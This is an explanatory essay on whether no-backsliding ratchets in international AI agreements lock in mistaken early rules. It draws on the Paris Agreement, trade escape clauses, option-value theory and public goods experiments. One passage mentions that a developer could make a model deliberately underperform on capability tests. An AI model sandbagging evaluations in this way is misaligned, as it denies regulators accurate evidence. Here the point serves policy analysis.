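# The risk that one-way ratchets lock in mistaken early AI rules

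## What a one-way ratchet is and how an early AI rule can be mistaken

A one-way ratchet, or no-backsliding norm, requires each new commitment to be at least as strong as the last. Climate law, human rights law and some American environmental statutes contain versions of it. A ratchet is appealing for AI because governments under competitive pressure may want to loosen safety rules soon after adopting them. The risk is that it makes a mistaken rule as hard to loosen as a good one.

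Suppose a state joins an international AI agreement and pledges to license every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, say 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). At first the threshold is a reasonable proxy for danger, because only a few very large models exceed it and they are the most capable ones. Some years later, though, developers can build models with dangerous abilities using a tenth of the computation, and these need no licence. Meanwhile, the developer of a large weather-forecasting model has to wait for a licence because the model exceeds the threshold, although nobody thinks it dangerous. The regulator wants to abolish the threshold and license models according to what tests show they can do. The no-backsliding norm allows it to add the tests and to lower the threshold to catch smaller models, but not to remove the old licensing duty.

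The example is invented, but better algorithms do keep reducing the computation that a given capability needs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction per year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over two years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of computation, and that computation is a limited predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and adopt a model.

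### Self-set commitments and the two kinds of ratchet

The agreement in the example uses self-set commitments, meaning that each state chooses the content of its own commitments but is bound to make, report and renew them. It is modelled on the UNFCCC's 2015 climate treaty, the *Paris Agreement*, under which each party writes its own "nationally determined contribution" and submits a new one every five years. Under Article 4.3, each contribution "will represent a progression beyond" the last. Article 4.11 lets a party adjust its current contribution at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but Article 4 has no equivalent provision for lowering it.

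Lawyers disagree about how strictly this ratchet binds states. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice read the word "will" in Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement as prescriptive, so that contributions must become more demanding over time. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds that reading hard to reconcile with the text, because the negotiators used "shall" in eleven other provisions of the same article where they meant a duty. She reads Article 4.3 as a strong expectation. She adds that the treaty's compliance committee can hold a state to account for failing to submit a contribution, but not for what the contribution contains. An AI agreement that borrowed the Paris wording would probably bind states just as weakly. States could then abandon its rules more easily, whether those rules were mistaken or sound.

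Write *c*ₜ for the strength of a state's commitment in round *t*. A weak ratchet requires *c*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *c*ₜ, and a strict ratchet, such as the Paris wording, requires *c*ₜ₊₁ > *c*ₜ. Under a weak ratchet, the state in the example can leave the threshold of its licensing scheme unchanged, even though the scheme does little. Under a strict one, it has to strengthen something in every round, and if its commitment consists only of the threshold, it must tighten that mistaken threshold.

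The notation represents strength as a single number, but an AI commitment is more likely to be a bundle of licences, tests, incident reports and security requirements. Whether a new bundle is at least as strong as the old one depends on whether the norm applies to each requirement separately or to the bundle as a whole. If it applies to each requirement, the regulator can never replace the compute threshold with capability tests, however much better the tests are. If it applies to the whole bundle, the regulator can do so, provided somebody can show that the new bundle is no weaker.

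### Three ways for a rule to be mistaken

A rule is mistaken if it does not reduce the risk it targets, costs more than it is worth, or targets the wrong risk.

The compute threshold is an example of a rule that stops reducing the risk it targets. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, relays four ways a developer can get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more computation when the model runs. The last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that if a model samples many answers or reasons for longer, 10²⁴ training operations may be enough for a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶.

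A rule can also achieve its purpose and still do more harm than good. Suppose a state pledges that an outside auditor will clear every new version of every model before release. The audits might well catch some dangerous behaviour. But if each one takes three months, they also delay repairs to security flaws, and they apply in full to narrow tools that pose little risk. The harm from these delays could outweigh the harm the audits prevent.

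An early rule can be mistaken because it targets the wrong risk. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give a railway example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They write that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much more dangerous problem of exploding pressure vessels. An AI counterpart would be a licensing scheme that screens chatbots for false answers while the serious harm comes from AI agents that break into computer systems.

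Whether a rule targets the wrong risk is partly a political question. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, Goldberg notes that governments' perceptions of AI risks differ sharply, particularly between developed and developing countries. One government may therefore see a rule as misdirected while another sees it as the main reason for the agreement.

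A rule can be reasonable on the evidence available when it is adopted and become mistaken later, as the threshold in the example did. A ratchet blocks only corrections that loosen or remove a requirement. *The Closing Window* concludes that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less computation than the threshold allows, the threshold must come down. Lowering the threshold tightens the rule, so a ratchet permits it.

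### Correction and backsliding

A relaxation is any lowering or removal of a requirement, whatever the reason. It is a correction if it removes or repairs a mistaken rule, and backsliding if it weakens a rule that works. Outsiders often can't tell which it is because they can't tell whether the rule worked. For example, other states see only that a developer needed a licence last year and doesn't need one now.

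When a state drops a rule, its own explanation gives other states almost no evidence of whether the rule was ineffective. A government will call the rule ineffective if it really was, but it has every reason to say the same about a sound rule that it dropped because a domestic company lobbied against it.

Something like this happened with the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission announced it would revise before the Act had fully come into force. As Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recount, commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision, and groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that the changes could undo hard-won protections. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser are uneasy that both sides were so certain of being right when nobody yet knows the long-term effects of AI on human decision-making.

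More evidence would help, but interested parties can influence the evidence too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers what conditions should allow states to raise an international cap on training computation. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition the agreement sets, regardless of the intent behind it. An actor who wanted to keep the cap could try to prevent the condition from being met, and might even cause AI incidents on purpose if the condition were an absence of incidents.

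The best argument for a plain ratchet is that if other states cannot reliably tell a correction from backsliding, a norm that forbids both spares them from having to try and makes breaches comparatively easy to spot. But it also blocks every correction that requires relaxing a rule, and how much harm that does depends on how often early AI rules turn out to be mistaken.

### Regulatory learning and the three escape valves

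Regulatory learning means changing rules in response to evidence about how they and the technology have performed. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments do not have to choose between acting now, with rules that may aim at the wrong goals, and waiting until the dangers are clear, because they can regulate more than once. In any field that keeps changing, they think it is crucial to revise the rules once regulators understand more. But they concede that rules usually persist even when new evidence counts against them, because agreement is often hard to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability. A ratchet makes it even harder to loosen a rule, while evidence that a rule is too weak can still lead to a stricter one.

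Concern about lock-in in AI governance predates the current treaty proposals. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared a single global AI institution with a patchwork of smaller ones, and warned that locking in an inadequate central structure could be worse than the patchwork. They argued that an institution that fails may discredit later attempts, and that an ineffective one that survives can block better ones. They were writing about the design of institutions, not the wording of commitments, so their argument applies to ratchets only by analogy. Their remedies, which include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, apply more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours compute thresholds, also recommends that regulators have the power to revise them quickly, and proposes using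 tests of model capabilities to recalibrate them.

An agreement can keep a ratchet and still allow some revision of this kind by including an escape valve, a provision that lets a state relax a rule under stated conditions without leaving the agreement.

- **Justified retrogression** allows a relaxation only if the state shows, under set tests, that it is warranted.
- **A sunset-and-replace clause** makes a rule expire on a fixed date and requires the state to adopt a successor.
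- **Equivalent substitution** lets a state replace one measure with another that gives at least the same protection.

### Ratchets in AI agreements and proposals

As of December 2026, no AI agreement or formal proposal for one is known to contain a progression or no-backsliding clause, though a less prominent draft may have one. Most of the better-known instruments and drafts also lack a system of self-set pledges that states must renew, which a Paris-style ratchet requires.

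Many existing AI instruments are voluntary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among these the G7's Hiroshima code, which has eleven commitments for developers of advanced models, and the frontier-safety commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, endorsed by more than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, is also voluntary. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding. States that ratify it must ensure that people develop and use AI in ways that respect international human rights commitments, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). They all take on the same duty, unlike in a system of national pledges that rise from round to round. There is no binding text on autonomous weapons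 yet. States meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but did not commit to binding rules.

The most detailed proposals start from common limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a group of states, led by the United States and China, that all accept the same FLOP limits on training runs. Under *Article XIV* of a separate draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a majority of the treaty's executive council may change definitions and methods of implementation, but an amendment to the main text fails if any party votes against it. This unanimity requirement could also lock in a mistaken rule, though it makes tightening as hard as loosening.

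Finke observes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an agreement to limit AI "has received little attention", and recommends a five-year agreement that is close to the reverse of a ratchet. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The closest thing to a progression norm is a sentence in an opinion article, Ana Palacio's *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, calls for a framework of evolving commitments with common definitions, thresholds for closer scrutiny and independent testing, each "regularly reviewed and strengthened over time". Read literally, this means that each element would only get stronger. But Palacio offers no draft clause and does not discuss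 what should happen when a review finds that an element has failed. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in Harvard International Review, also considers the climate treaty as a model. It describes how states submit increasingly strong pledges under political pressure, but does not propose the same rule for AI pledges.

Because there is no AI ratchet to observe, most of the evidence about how one would treat mistaken rules comes from other fields. Economists have theories about when it is better to bind oneself and when to keep a choice open. Laboratory experiments and trade data provide evidence on whether people and states promise less at the start if every promise becomes a future minimum. Case histories describe mistaken rules that proved hard to undo, and human rights law and American water and energy law contain working tests for when a rule may be relaxed. The only direct source is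 the record of AI rules since 2021. Those rules were under no international ratchet, so they can show how early AI rules go wrong and how governments change them, but not what a ratchet would have prevented.

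## Theory: the value of binding commitments against the value of changing course

### Why a government might tie its own hands

A government may want to bind itself because it expects pressure later that it now wants to resist. Suppose it requires developers to test whether a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, and the tests delay each release by a month. The delay seems acceptable when the government adopts the rule. Two years later a foreign rival releases a better model, domestic companies complain that they are losing customers, and the same delay seems too long, although the weapons are as dangerous as before. The companies have good reason to lobby for repeal if the government is free to drop the rule. An agreement that forbids repeal makes their task harder, because they have to persuade the government to break or leave the agreement.

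Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks this pressure already shapes AI policy. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that giving up oversight doesn't produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If he is right, a state that relaxes a sound rule gains a few months' advantage and gives its rivals a reason to relax theirs. A ratchet that binds all the rivals makes the first relaxation less likely.

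Public concern also rises and falls. A ratchet preserves what a government adopted when concern was highest, which is useful if people later forget a real danger but not if the concern was excessive. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. A ratchet would keep rules adopted out of fear even after the fear had passed.

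A ratchet can also reassure other states. A government will accept costly testing more readily if it expects its rivals to keep testing too, and a rival's promise is more credible if the rival can't withdraw it next year. The amount of added assurance depends on whether anyone can check compliance and on what happens to a state that relaxes its rules anyway. It would be modest if the agreement binds states as weakly as Rajamani thinks the Paris Agreement does.

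Companies have more reason to invest in complying with a rule they expect to last. Suppose a developer can spend $15 million on an automated testing system that saves it $10 million a year in fees to outside testers. If the testing rule is certain to last two years, the system saves $20 million, more than it costs. If the developer sees a 60% chance that the government will repeal the rule after one year, the expected saving is only $14 million, so the developer keeps paying the outside testers. It then has more to gain from repeal, which would end those fees.

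The evidence for this effect in AI is thin. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, but he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, which suggests that legal uncertainty can deter investment. Neither source compares a permanent rule with an equally clear one that a government can repeal.

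Investment in compliance also protects mistaken rules. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that statutes create compliance regimes with their own constituencies, so even a badly designed law stays in place. For example, an outside testing firm will defend a testing requirement whether or not the tests find anything.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it for decisions about developing land. If a planner leaves a valley wild this year, she can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but if she floods it now, she can't restore it afterwards. If she expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, she should hesitate to build even when building looks slightly better today.

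Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in a 1994 book on investment. In a paper on how much capacity a company should build, Pindyck describes an irreversible investment as "killing" an option, because the company can no longer wait for news about demand and costs before it decides. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) used simulations to show that, for reasonable parameter values, an investor does best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

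A state that adopts a rule under a ratchet is in a similar position, because it gives up the chance to drop the rule when better evidence arrives. It should therefore commit only if the rule looks clearly better than break-even. The factor of two doesn't carry over, though, because waiting may leave people exposed to the danger the rule was meant to reduce, whereas an investor loses some profit.

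Because a ratchet blocks only loosening, option value favours a weak start, even when a strict rule looks best on present evidence.

### The ratchet principle

Economists who studied central planning found a related reason to start low. Planners commonly based an enterprise's next target partly on its current output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed how an enterprise in this position weighs a higher reward for good performance now against more ambitious targets later. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above its target, and the planners add half of any excess to next year's target. An extra unit earns 1 this year but reduces next year's bonus by 0.5. A manager who cares about next year will hold some output back.

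The ratchet effect in an international agreement works through promises. If every pledge becomes a future minimum, a government that would otherwise pledge to test all large models may pledge to test only the very largest, in case the wider duty proves too expensive. In Weitzman's example, planners raise a factory's target when it performs well, but a no-backsliding norm like the Paris Agreement's raises the minimum only when a state promises more. A cautious government can therefore pledge to test only the very largest models and still test all large models in practice.

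If governments did that, the ratchet effect would weaken the pledges more than the actual protection. But testing that a government had not pledged would give other states no assurance, and the government could stop it at any time. The ratchet would therefore fail to protect the part of the policy that the government was unsure about. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people hold back in this way.

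### Escape clauses

Trade negotiators have long had to decide how firmly to bind governments that can't foresee future pressure at home. Almost all trade agreements contain a provision that lets a country suspend a concession without violating the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) presents a model to explain why.

Two countries benefit from low trade barriers, but each would do better if it protected its own industry while the other stayed open. The gain from protection varies between periods because domestic companies sometimes apply much more political pressure than usual, and neither government can predict when. In each period, a government can keep the agreement, break it, or raise its barriers and pay an agreed penalty, *k*. If it pays, the other country doesn't retaliate, and both cooperate again in the next period.

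The result depends on the size of the penalty. Let *K* be the penalty at which a government is indifferent between accepting it and leaving for good.

- If *k* is very low, governments escape so often that the agreement achieves little.
- If *k* is moderate, they keep their promises in ordinary periods and pay to escape when pressure is high.
- If *k* is above *K*, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether, and over a long enough time such pressure is bound to come.

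Rosendorff and Milner find support for this in trade history. The escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, required a country to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less demanding anti-dumping provisions over two thousand times after 1970, and also pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". Negotiators later banned those limits and made the escape clause easier to use by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of each use. The penalty for escape can also become too high. Rosendorff and Milner link the British and Italian exits from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied currencies together, in 1992 to its increasingly strict rules on when members could devalue.

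In this model, a ratchet with no escape valve makes the penalty infinite. The ratchet holds until a government finds one of its commitments intolerable, and then that government may leave and abandon its sound commitments too. With an escape valve, it could relax only the intolerable one.

Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms when they expect it to last, because they will have to live with those terms for longer. A ratchet raises the stakes of the first bargain for the same reason, and an escape clause lowers them.

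The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements either allow withdrawal after notice or expire on a set date, but they do not allow a temporary escape. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that governments face fewer domestic surprises in arms control because the public and interest groups are less involved and the military often takes part in the negotiations. An AI agreement might deal with similar dangers, but it would regulate large commercial companies with customers and lobbyists. On that reasoning, it would need an escape clause more than an arms treaty does.

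However, the model doesn't show whether an escape clause would free states from the mistaken rules, because its uncertainty is about political pressure and nobody in it learns that free trade was a mistake. An escape in the model is brief backsliding that the other country tolerates because it may want to do the same one day. A correction has to be permanent, and a state that faced a penalty in every period it stayed free of a mistaken rule might give up and keep the rule.

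A penalty also sorts governments by how badly they want to relax a rule, which is a poor guide to whether the rule is mistaken. The later paper *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) covers governments that know their own political pressures while others don't. Even so, a government captured by a powerful company may be as willing to accept the penalty as one whose licensing scheme has plainly failed. A valve has to require evidence about the rule itself to separate the two cases.

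Rosendorff and Milner also considered sunset provisions and planned renegotiation as other ways to make an agreement flexible. They expected both to be more burdensome than an escape clause, and they expected states to use them less.

### When the harm is irreversible too

Option value can favour strict rules, although it seems to favour caution about binding ones. If a developer publishes the parameters of a model that can help people build weapons, nobody can recall all the copies. Abiri's worst case is a race to deploy systems that humans cannot control, which he compares to pushing "a button we cannot un-push". A government can therefore lose options by relaxing a sound rule, if that lets such a harm happen, just as it can by locking in a mistaken one.

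Environmental economists have studied this conflict. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* examines a case where pollution does partly permanent damage and the cost of preventing it cannot be fully recovered. The permanent damage is a reason to act sooner and more strictly, while the sunk cost is a reason to act later or do less. The balance between them depends on their relative size.

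When harm from AI would be permanent, governments have a good reason to adopt a strict rule early. That alone doesn't justify making the rule permanent, because a government could adopt it now and drop it only if it proved mistaken. A ratchet is justified only if governments will sometimes drop the strict rule when they should have kept it.

Mistaken rules can also do permanent damage. Dickinson warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and entrench incumbents. Gans gives a comparable example from nuclear power, where military criteria drove early technical choices at the expense of criteria that might have favoured safety and efficiency, and the industry then found it hard to change course. An AI rule written around one kind of model could steer developers away from a safer kind, and repealing the rule ten years later would not make up for the research they had not done on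 it.

### An illustration in two periods

The following example uses invented numbers. A government adopts a rule in the first period and finds out in the second whether it was sound. With probability *p* the rule is sound and yields a benefit *B* in the second period. Otherwise it is mistaken and causes harm *C* in that period. The first period is the same whatever happens later, so only the second matters.

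Under a ratchet, the rule stays in either case, so its expected value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* = 0.6 and *B* = *C* = 10, this is 6 − 4 = 2.

If the government is free to repeal the rule and repeals it only when it is mistaken, the expected value is 6. The difference of 4 is the option value of being able to repeal. But suppose lobbying or a change of mood also leads the government to drop a sound rule with probability *q*. The value of free reversal is then *p*(1 − *q*)*B*, which is 3 when *q* = 0.5. The ratchet wins when

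*pqB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

that is, when the sound rules it saves are worth more than the mistaken ones it preserves. With these numbers, the government would have to drop more than 67% of its sound rules before the ratchet was the better choice.

If the sound rule prevents an irreversible disaster, so that *B* = 100 while *C* remains 10, the break-even value of *q* falls to about 0.07. Even a government that drops only one sound rule in ten would then do better under a ratchet. If the mistaken rule does equally lasting damage, so that *C* is also 100, the break-even value goes back to 0.67. A large danger therefore favours a ratchet only if mistaken rules against it would do much less damage than the danger itself.

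An escape valve could do better than either. If it removes 80% of mistaken rules and 10% of sound ones, its value at *B* = 10 is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.6.

| | *B* = 10 | *B* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratchet | 2 | 56 |
| Free reversal with *q* = 0.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Escape valve | 4.6 | 53.2 |

At *B* = 100 the valve is slightly worse than the plain ratchet, because losing a tenth of the sound rules does more harm than keeping all the mistaken ones. In general, a valve beats the ratchet only if the share of mistaken rules it removes, divided by the share of sound rules it removes, exceeds *pB*/((1 − *p*)*C*). This threshold rises from 1.5 at *B* = 10 to 15 at *B* = 100, so a more dangerous risk requires a more accurate valve. The valve in the example has a ratio of 8.

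Free reversal can be judged in the same way, as a valve that removes every mistaken rule and a share *q* of the sound ones, though it is generous to assume that a free government removes every mistaken rule. If it removes only half of the mistaken rules and half of the sound ones, free reversal is worth 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the ratchet. How often governments change their rules matters less than whether they are much more likely to remove mistaken rules than sound ones.

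The example's most serious omission is the ratchet effect, because the example assumes that the government adopts the same rule with or without a ratchet. Suppose instead that the ratchet leads the government to adopt a rule half as strong, which halves both the benefit and the cost. At *B* = 100, the value of the ratchet then falls from 56 to 28, below the value of 30 under free reversal. The weaker rule also protects people less in the first period. Whether a ratchet is better than free reversal can therefore depend on how much it weakens first pledges, which can be studied with experiments and trade data.

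The example omits some effects that favour the ratchet, such as extra investment in compliance and assurance to other states. It also omits the possibility that a government withdraws from the agreement. And it treats *p* as known, although governments disagree about whether a given rule is likely to be sound.

### What AI commentators assume

Much of the debate about regulating AI early is a disagreement about these quantities, although the participants put no numbers on them. Dickinson and Frazier think *p* is low for hasty, technology-specific rules. They believe legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their example is compute thresholds, which legislators meant to cover a few of the largest models but which many more will soon exceed. They also think mistaken rules tend to last. If so, a ratchet would prolong some of them but do less additional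 harm than it first appears, because many would have stayed anyway.

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer to rely mostly on the common law, in which courts apply general standards such as reasonable care to each new case, and lawsuits reveal what went wrong. This approach works poorly for irreversible harms, because courts usually act after somebody has been hurt. Dickinson and Frazier allow targeted, temporary statutes for truly novel, systemic risks. They say any such statute should take effect only once the regulator can enforce it, and should expire unless the evidence supports renewing it. But they doubt that legislators will write such laws, since voters reward visible action and a revision can look like backtracking.

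Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, is also pessimistic about comprehensive rules. He argues that the right scope of regulation depends on technical details that keep changing. In his account, drafters of the European Union's AI Act repeatedly aimed at one kind of AI development, but the field had moved on. He would not know what comprehensive law to recommend even if the American government asked him. He is more confident about measures that don't depend on the technology, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations.

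Because of that distinction, an agreement might apply a ratchet to some duties and not to others. If *B* and *C* were equal and reporting duties had a 90% chance of being sound, a ratchet on them would be worthwhile once *q* exceeded 0.11. If a detailed licensing scheme had only a 40% chance, no value of *q* would justify a ratchet on it. These probabilities are again invented.

Leicht wrote just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He was glad the moratorium failed, because governments might need to act on AI urgently at any time. It would have stopped states from adding rules, whereas a ratchet stops them from removing rules. His objection to "tying yourself to the mast" could apply to both, though he doesn't discuss ratchets.

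Leicht also considers rules that would take effect only when AI reached a specified level of capability. In principle these would avoid regulating too early, but he thinks they would work badly because current measurements are either vague or easy to manipulate. A developer could, for instance, make a model underperform on the relevant test. An escape valve that relied on similar tests would have the same weakness.

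In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting until the dangers of AI are clear to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and point out that inaction is also a decision that shapes society. In the two-period example, a government that adopts no rule gets zero in the second period, less than it would get under the ratchet, free reversal or the valve. Abiri makes the stronger claim that deregulation does not deliver even the economic and security benefits its supporters promise. If he is right, *C* is small for well-designed rules and the pressure to drop them is mostly pressure to backslide.

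How much is lost by waiting depends partly on how governments learn. Gans compares two possibilities in a model of AI adoption. In one, regulators discover harms only when people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. In the other, they can discover harms in a laboratory without wider use. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed in an earlier model that information arrives over time, whatever the level of adoption, and they recommended delay.

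A technology might yield a benefit of 1 in each period but have a 60% chance of also doing damage of 2. (These numbers are illustrative and not Gans's own.) Without any learning, nobody should adopt it, since the expected result in each period is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But if full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can abandon it if so, there is a 40% chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period. If second-period benefits count for 90% of current ones, that chance is worth 0.36. The total over both periods is then −0.2 + 0.36 = 0.16, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first in order to learn.

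In Gans's model, an optimistic planner who learns from use becomes more cautious about adopting a technology that society cannot later abandon, while a pessimistic planner may still adopt a little in order to learn. If researchers can discover the harm in the laboratory, learning gives no reason to speed up adoption, and an optimistic planner should wait to adopt such a technology.

Gans models the adoption of AI, not of rules, but the reasoning partly carries over. A regulator often can't find out what an audit requirement costs, or how many dangerous models it catches, until developers have to comply with it. That is a reason to try the requirement early, especially if the regulator can drop it after a bad result. Under a ratchet, the regulator has to keep the requirement even after learning that it has failed, so an early trial is worth less. The loss is smaller if the regulator can test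 the requirement in a pilot scheme before pledging it internationally.

The analogy is limited because a rule also affects what a government can learn about AI. A licensing duty that keeps a model off the market prevents any harms the model would have caused, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether there would have been any. A reporting duty, by contrast, generates evidence about both the model and the rule.

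Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, propose combining binding minimum standards that reflect current knowledge with a process that keeps revising them. They don't say that each revision should be at least as strict as the last. They acknowledge that adaptive governance risks regulatory uncertainty and capture by industry. Uncertainty weakens the incentive to invest in compliance, and capture makes the revision process more likely to remove sound rules.

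## Experiments and trade data: how a ratchet changes first commitments

In the two-period example, a ratchet that halved the strength of a government's first rule was worse than free reversal, even when the danger was large. The example assumed the halving, but economists have measured in laboratory games how much people cut their first commitments under a ratchet. Tariff schedules give some evidence about governments, and television sales give some about companies.

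### The public goods game

The laboratory studies use versions of the public goods game. In a simple version, four players each receive 100 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. Each player then receives half a token for every token in the pot. A player who contributes a token therefore loses half a token, while the group as a whole gains one. Each player ends with 200 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 100 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 250 tokens and the others end with 150 each.

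Purely selfish players would contribute nothing, but real players usually contribute fairly generously at first and then give less, because many people cooperate only as long as others do.

A contribution can represent any commitment that burdens one state and benefits all of them, such as a testing rule that slows domestic developers but makes a dangerous release less likely. Researchers add a ratchet by forbidding players to contribute less than they did in the previous round.

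### The first ratchet experiment

Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, ran such a game at the University of Magdeburg with 340 participants in groups of four. Thirty groups played without a ratchet, 28 with a weak one (contribute at least as much as last time) and 27 with a strict one (contribute more than last time). Each group played the five-period game five times, and the minimum went back to zero at the start of each game.

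Gallier and Sturm's payoffs differed slightly from those in the simple version. Each additional token a player kept was worth less than the one before, so a selfish player would contribute 15 out of 100, and the group did best if everybody contributed 90. They report contributions as a cooperation rate, which is 0% at 15 tokens and 100% at 90.

The results were very different from what selfish, rational players would produce. The ratchets would make almost no difference to such players, who would contribute 15 in every period with a weak ratchet or none, and would raise their contributions from 13 to 17 under a strict one.

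| | First period | Last period | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ratchet | 49.4% | 28.7% | 39.8% |
| Weak ratchet | 11.3% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Strict ratchet | 10.1% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

Both ratchets made contributions rise over the five periods, but not by enough to make up for the low start. The differences between the weak and the strict ratchet were small and not statistically significant. This suggests that replacing the strict Paris wording with "at least as strong" in an AI agreement would not do much to prevent low first pledges.

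Players were cautious from the first period of the first game, before anyone could have taken advantage of them. The cooperation rate in that period was 57.4% without a ratchet and 21.7% with a weak one. Experience made them more cautious, and by the fifth game the first-period rates were 45.7% without a ratchet, 7.6% with a weak one and 1.5% with a strict one.

Gallier and Sturm attribute the low start to fear of free riders. A player who contributes a lot and gets little back can contribute less next time if there is no ratchet, but with one she has to keep contributing until the game ends. In line with this, players who had contributed more than their partners in one game reduced their cooperation rate in the next by about 7 points under the weak ratchet and 9 under the strict one, but by less than 1 point without a ratchet.

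### A second experiment with a different total

In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) tested a weak ratchet again, this time with 368 participants playing the simple version of the game for a single run of five rounds. They also had some groups make one decision per round and others make five smaller ones.

| Average contribution, out of 100 | No ratchet | Weak ratchet |
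| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision per round | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions per round | 59.5 | 58.4 |

The ratchet made no significant difference to the average in either row. But Gallier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the effect of more frequent decisions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the ratchet.

Two large changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Among groups that decided once per round, players under the ratchet contributed 20.9 tokens in the first round, compared with 46.4 without it. By the last round, they contributed 35.6, while contributions without the ratchet had fallen to 11.1.

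The ratchet cut the first commitment by 55% in both experiments, although it reduced total cooperation in only one. In Gallier and Sturm's experiment, the first-period rates, converted back into tokens, are about 52 without a ratchet and 23 with a weak one. In the other experiment, the first commitment fell from 46.4 to 20.9.

In groups without a ratchet, contributions fell by about 30% over the five periods in the earlier experiment and by about 75% in the later one. The ratchet prevented both declines, but this made up for the low initial contributions of the groups with a ratchet only in the later experiment, where the decline was larger.

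Gallier and colleagues also simulated the game with artificial players. Half of them never contributed, and the other half adjusted their contributions to what their partners had done. In the simulation, total contributions were the same with and without the ratchet if the cooperative players started at 41% of their usual contribution under the ratchet. The real players started at 45%, and their totals with and without the ratchet were nearly equal.

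In both experiments, groups under the ratchet were contributing more than the others by the end, so the ratchet might have done better in a longer game. But some of the late decline without a ratchet probably happened because players knew the game was about to end. States in a treaty with no final round would have less reason to stop cooperating on a particular date.

### Why some experiments favour a ratchet

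Two older experiments appear to contradict these results. Dorsey (1992) found that people contributed more to a public good when they could only raise their pledges than when they could also lower them. Kurzban and co-authors (2001) found the same effect, especially when players saw only the smallest pledge in their group.

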